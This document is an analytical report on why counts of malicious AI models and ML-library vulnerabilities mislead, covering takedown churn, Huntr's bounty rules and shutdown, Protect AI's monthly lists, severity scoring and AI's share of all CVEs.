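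The repositories had more than 32,000 downloads in total, 28,412 of them for one repository that contained no working model. A strict count of malicious models might leave out this repository, the most downloaded in the campaign, and a count of pickle payloads would miss this kind of attack. Pluto estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000. Its researchers also saw nine machines, probably from one cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later. Neither observation shows how many servers were infected, but both are closer to a measure of harm than the download counts are.

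Takedowns can also increase the count. Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the accounts linked to the first wave after complaints, and Antipov reports that another 19 repositories appeared within days. An attacker who uploads again after a takedown adds more to a yearly count of new uploads than one whose first upload stays online.

The largest counts are of pages that are not models. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) reports that JFrog found 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces (pages that host apps) and 1,559 GitHub repositories advertising video game cheats and similar tools. Visitors who ran the installer got a program designed to steal browser passwords and gaming sessions, but opening a page did not infect them. JFrog did not establish how many people ran the installer.

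A count of all malicious pages on Hugging Face could include 3,501 from this one operation, seven times JFrog's total for malicious models in 2025. The same accounts also held 201 model repositories, some with the same advertisements and some empty. An automated count of model repositories under blocked accounts would include all 201, but on the evidence so far, a count of models that carry a payload should include none of them.

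## Counting vulnerabilities in machine-learning libraries

Flaws in the software that loads or serves models look easier to count than malicious models, because many have an identifier in a public catalogue.

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a numbered entry that normally covers one flaw in one product. GCVE's *CVE-2023-6753* (2023) is a typical entry for a flaw in MLflow, a tool for storing and tracking models. It names the product, the affected versions and the kind of weakness. This one is a path traversal, which lets an attacker reach files outside the folder the program should be using. A CVE doesn't mean that anyone has used the flaw in an attack.

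Most CVEs also have a severity score from 0 to 10. The *Weekly Vulnerabilities Summary* from Saudi Arabia's cybersecurity authority (NCA) uses the common bands, in which "critical" starts at 9.0. Bulletins from the US cybersecurity agency (CISA), such as *Vulnerability Summary for the Week of May 13, 2024* (2024), have no critical band and label everything from 7.0 upward "high", so a flaw that scores 9.0 or above can be critical in one list and high in the other.

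### How Huntr handled a report

A bug bounty is a program that pays outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities. Huntr began in 2020 as a bounty platform for all kinds of open-source software, and by 2022 it was the world's fifth-largest issuer of CVE numbers, according to Protect AI. Protect AI bought it in August 2023 and restricted it to AI software. Other projects had to leave, including the marketing tool Mautic, which moved its vulnerability reports to GitHub. A chart of Huntr's CVEs would therefore have a break in 2023 caused by the narrower scope, not by a change in software security. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, acquired Huntr in July 2025.

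Under Huntr's September 2025 guidelines, a hunter reported a flaw in a library through a form that only the hunter, the project's maintainers and Huntr's administrators could see. Huntr invited the maintainers to judge whether the flaw was real, and if they didn't respond, its own team decided within 45 days. The hunter then received a bounty, and the flaw received a CVE where appropriate. Maintainers could earn a separate bounty by fixing the flaw. Huntr queued the report for publication 90 days after submission, though maintainers could ask for more time.

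Huntr handles reports about model file formats through a different program, in which it commits to less. It aims to review these reports within 45 days but doesn't commit to assigning a CVE or to publishing on any schedule. By June 2026, its *Participation Terms* also barred hunters from disclosing their reports to third parties. Some of these flaws become public, such as CVE-2025-1550 in Keras, but the rules don't require it, and the public series probably misses much of the work closest to model hubs.

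Under its guidelines for libraries, Huntr usually treats a report that a local library loads pickle files as informational, unless the library includes a server to which a remote user could send the file. The rule is reasonable because pickle's ability to run code is well known, and without the rule every library that uses the format could be counted as vulnerable. But it also means the most common way for a malicious model to attack its user barely appears in the count.

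Maintainers can also disagree that a flaw exists. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers Transformer-XL Model Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2025) describes a flaw that lets a malicious model file run code when a victim opens it. The Zero Day Initiative, a bounty program run by the security company Trend Micro, reported the flaw to another bounty program in November 2024, and the vendor rejected the report the next month. The initiative published it anyway in December 2025. A count by discovery date would put this flaw in 2024, a count by publication date would put it in 2025, and a count of flaws that vendors accept would leave it out.

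### The monthly reports

In November 2023, Protect AI began publishing lists of vulnerabilities found by its own researchers and Huntr's bug hunters. The critical counts below come from the severity ratings in those lists, except in three months. For February, SecurityWeek reported one critical flaw and seven high-severity ones, although four of the scores it printed were 9.0 or above. BeyondMachines, a security news site, counted at least 16 critical flaws in what appears to be the April list. The October figures are from The Hacker News' *Open-Source AI and ML Models* (2024). The table omits the December 2023 report, and a dash means there is no critical count.

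| Report | Vulnerabilities | Critical | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 15 | 8 | Protect AI (2023) |
| January 2024 | 8 | 6 | Protect AI (2024) |
| February 2024 | 8 | 1, or at least 4 by score | Protect AI; SecurityWeek |
| March 2024 | 9 | – | Protect AI |
| April 2024 | 48 | At least 16 | Protect AI (2024); BeyondMachines |
| May 2024 | 32 | 7 | Protect AI |
| June 2024 | 31 | 12 | Protect AI |
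| July 2024 | 20 | 4 | Protect AI |
| August 2024 | 20 | 8 | Protect AI |
| September 2024 | 20 | 3 | Protect AI |
| October 2024 | A little over 36 | At least 3 | The Hacker News |

The series appears to end in October 2024. Protect AI presented the 48 vulnerabilities in its April list as 220% growth since November. The percentage is correct, but November's 15 had accumulated since August, and the lists from January to March had only eight or nine entries each. The number jumped in April, then fell by more than half by July. May's list was four times as long as January's but had only one more critical flaw.

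News coverage added errors. SiliconANGLE's *Protect AI warns of increasing security risks in open-source AI and ML* (2024) described all 20 of July's vulnerabilities as critical, but the list has four critical ones. SecurityWeek's *Artificial Intelligence* section gave 32 vulnerabilities for June instead of 31.

Sources can also date the same flaw differently. The MLflow flaw CVE-2023-6753 entered the public catalogue in December 2023 but appeared in Protect AI's list for February 2024. Anyone comparing the two sources by year would count it under 2023 in the catalogue and under 2024 in Protect AI's list.

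### What an attacker would need

One of April's flaws was in PyTorch Serve, a program that runs models on a server and answers requests from other software. Someone able to reach the server over a network could upload a model containing malicious code, which would run when the server deployed the model. The attacker didn't need to trick anyone into downloading a file, but the operator had to have left the server open to outsiders. The maintainers responded by updating their security documentation. The flaw adds one to the count whether it is considered a fault in the program or a mistake by careless operators.

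A flaw on February's list was much closer to the danger on Hugging Face. A bug hunter showed that one component of the Transformers library could run code from a malicious model on the hub, though in this case the attacker needed a user to load the model. Protect AI thought that an attack might spread by itself from victim to victim.

Most entries in the May and June lists are instead ordinary flaws in web applications built around AI models, such as letting one customer see another's data or a low-level user create an administrator account. These are real problems for the companies that run the applications, but they have little bearing on whether a model is safe to download.

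### Why more reports need not mean more risk

Vulnerabilities are counted only after someone looks for them, so the count depends on how many people are looking and where. In late 2023 bug hunting in machine-learning tools was still "in its infancy", according to Dark Reading, and the Zero Day Initiative had seen little demand for it. Protect AI opened the new Huntr with a $50,000 contest focused on Hugging Face's Transformers library. But by June 2026, Huntr's *Select your report type* listed maximum rewards of $1,500 for a flaw in an open-source repository and $3,000 for one in a model file. The model-file flaws were also the least likely to appear in public figures.

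Membership is a poor measure of effort. Protect AI reported more than 10,000 members in August 2023, more than 13,000 in November and more than 15,000 in February 2024. It still gave that last figure in September, although the monthly lists had grown from eight entries to 48 and then shrunk to 20. The number of people who submitted reports would be more useful.

Hunters also tend to concentrate on a few projects. Three projects (the LoLLMs chat software, AnythingLLM and ZenML) account for 20 of the 32 entries in Protect AI's May list. In June, nine of the 31 entries were in Lunary, a toolkit for language-model applications, up from three in May. Once someone finds that a project handles permissions badly, several more reports about it are likely to follow, so a jump in the total may mean only that hunters have found one badly protected application.

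The counts also depend on the rules for what qualifies. One of May's "high" severity entries was a way to use a Lunary feature without paying for it. Huntr's 2025 guidelines would normally classify a payment bypass with no security implications as informational. The guidelines also generally let maintainers refuse a CVE, and the March and May lists each contain a vulnerability without one.

Adding up the monthly lists would count some flaws twice. July's list repeats a LoLLMs flaw from June and an AnythingLLM flaw from May, and August's repeats a flaw in the Paddle library from May. The later lists also include general Python packages, such as setuptools, which programmers use to install and package software. AI projects depend on these packages, but so do many other Python projects.

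### Severity compared with the national database

*Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories* (Ayala and Garcia, 2025) is a conference poster and the best independent study of Huntr's reports. Ayala and Garcia collected 6,427 reports, some about AI software and some from Huntr's earlier years as a general platform. Of the AI vulnerabilities, 72.2% were high severity (48.6%) or critical (23.6%). In the US National Vulnerability Database, which adds scores and other details to CVEs, 24.6% of the 2022 entries were high or critical.

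The large gap doesn't show that AI software has worse flaws. Huntr asked for reports of flaws with real-world impact and discouraged minor ones, while the national database includes trivial flaws too. The poster's figures for the database also have no separate critical band, which suggests that they use an older version of the scoring system that generally gives lower scores. A fairer test would compare Huntr's reports on AI software with its reports on other software, all scored the same way.

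Ayala and Garcia did make that comparison for fixes, and found that 49.5% of the AI vulnerabilities with a severity rating remained unfixed after disclosure, against 0.3% of the others. They attribute this to the difficulty of fixing AI software. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that developers had more time to fix the other vulnerabilities. The general reports date from September 2023 or earlier, while some of the AI reports were new when the researchers collected them in early 2025. But age alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

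In its monthly reports for January and May through September 2024, Protect AI marked all 131 entries as fixed. If around half of Huntr's disclosed AI vulnerabilities had no fix, those reports can't have been a representative sample. Protect AI said it worked with maintainers to get fixes out before publication, and it may have held back flaws that were still open. If so, the number of entries in a month depended partly on how fast maintainers released fixes.

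The poster also reports that 44.4% of the CVE numbers assigned to Huntr's AI vulnerabilities were missing from the national database. Ayala and Garcia partly blame a halt in the database's processing of CVEs in 2024. A count of AI vulnerabilities from that database in early 2025 would have missed nearly half of Huntr's, and a later rise could simply reflect the database adding the missing entries.

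### When reports became too cheap

The Apache Software Foundation, which supports hundreds of open-source projects, used to look at Huntr reports as a courtesy but has stopped. In its notice *huntr.com discontinued*, online by June 2026, Apache writes that "the volume exploded and the quality imploded". It suggests the closing of other bounty programs and the spread of language-model tools as possible causes. Most of the reports Apache receives from all sources now involve such tools, but it found those from Huntr especially sloppy. Apache told Huntr about the decision and got no response.

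In *Stop Writing Reports, Start Breaking AI*, Huntr said it was leaving bounties because of slow reviews, duplicate reports and arguments over severity scores, and because it wanted to relieve maintainers of the work. It didn't mention AI-written reports. The program for open-source libraries closed to new submissions on June 30, 2026, and Huntr locked it a month later. Huntr said that reports still unprocessed at that point would stay private, and that it couldn't guarantee access to old reports after October. The public record may therefore shrink, and nobody can use the unprocessed reports to work out how many real flaws hunters were finding at the end. Huntr planned to continue the model-file program and move it to competitions later.

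The large number of reports did not lead to a similarly large number of CVEs. GCVE's scorecard for Huntr covers 40 records over the 180 days before June 2026, or about seven a month. That is far below the 20 to 48 a month that Protect AI was listing from April 2024, although the two series don't match exactly because some entries in the 2024 lists had CVEs from other issuers.

Other bounty programs had similar trouble. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, ended theirs on January 31, 2026, to reduce the burden of bad reports (daniel.haxx.se, *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, 2026). Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source program in October, after invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers, according to Markovic's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026).

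AI also finds real flaws, which can strain a program just as badly. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* covers a program that had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012. HackerOne, the bounty platform behind the announcement, said AI was making discovery faster and broader, so the balance between paying for discoveries and paying for fixes had to change. A rise in submissions could therefore come from better searching, worse reports or both. Reviewers can tell which only from the share of submissions they confirm, and confirming them is slow when reviewers are overwhelmed.

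### AI's share of all CVEs

The security company TrendAI made a wider count that doesn't depend on one bounty program. It found 2,130 AI-related CVEs in 2025, up 34.6% from 2024. JFrog counted 48,244 CVEs of all kinds in 2025, up 20.7%. By these two counts, AI-related CVEs made up 4.4% of the total in 2025. The growth rates imply about 1,580 AI-related CVEs out of 39,962 in 2024, or 4.0%.

AI's share rose modestly in 2025 if one uses the 2024 total in JFrog's 2026 report, 39,962. JFrog's previous report gave just over 33,000 for 2024, which would put AI's share that year at about 4.8% and mean that it fell in 2025. The higher total is the better base because it comes from the same report as the 2025 total. But the two totals differ by nearly 7,000, which is more than three times the number of AI-related CVEs that TrendAI found in 2025.

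The definition of "AI-related" matters just as much. A narrow one might cover only libraries that train or run models. A broader one could add chat applications, drivers for AI chips, and general packages like those in Protect AI's later lists. Even with the higher base, moving about 220 of the 2,130 CVEs out of the AI category would erase the rise in AI's share. The boundary also shifts as ordinary products add AI features. A flaw in an office program's new assistant could count as AI-related even if the same kind of flaw in the old program would not have.

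AI-related CVEs are also different from CVEs that people find with AI. The Hacker News reported in October 2024 that Protect AI had released Vulnhuntr, which uses a language model to search Python code for unknown flaws. Vulnhuntr works on any Python program, not only machine-learning libraries. If AI helps people find flaws in all kinds of software, the total number of CVEs rises, and the AI-related share can fall even while the number of flaws in machine-learning libraries grows.
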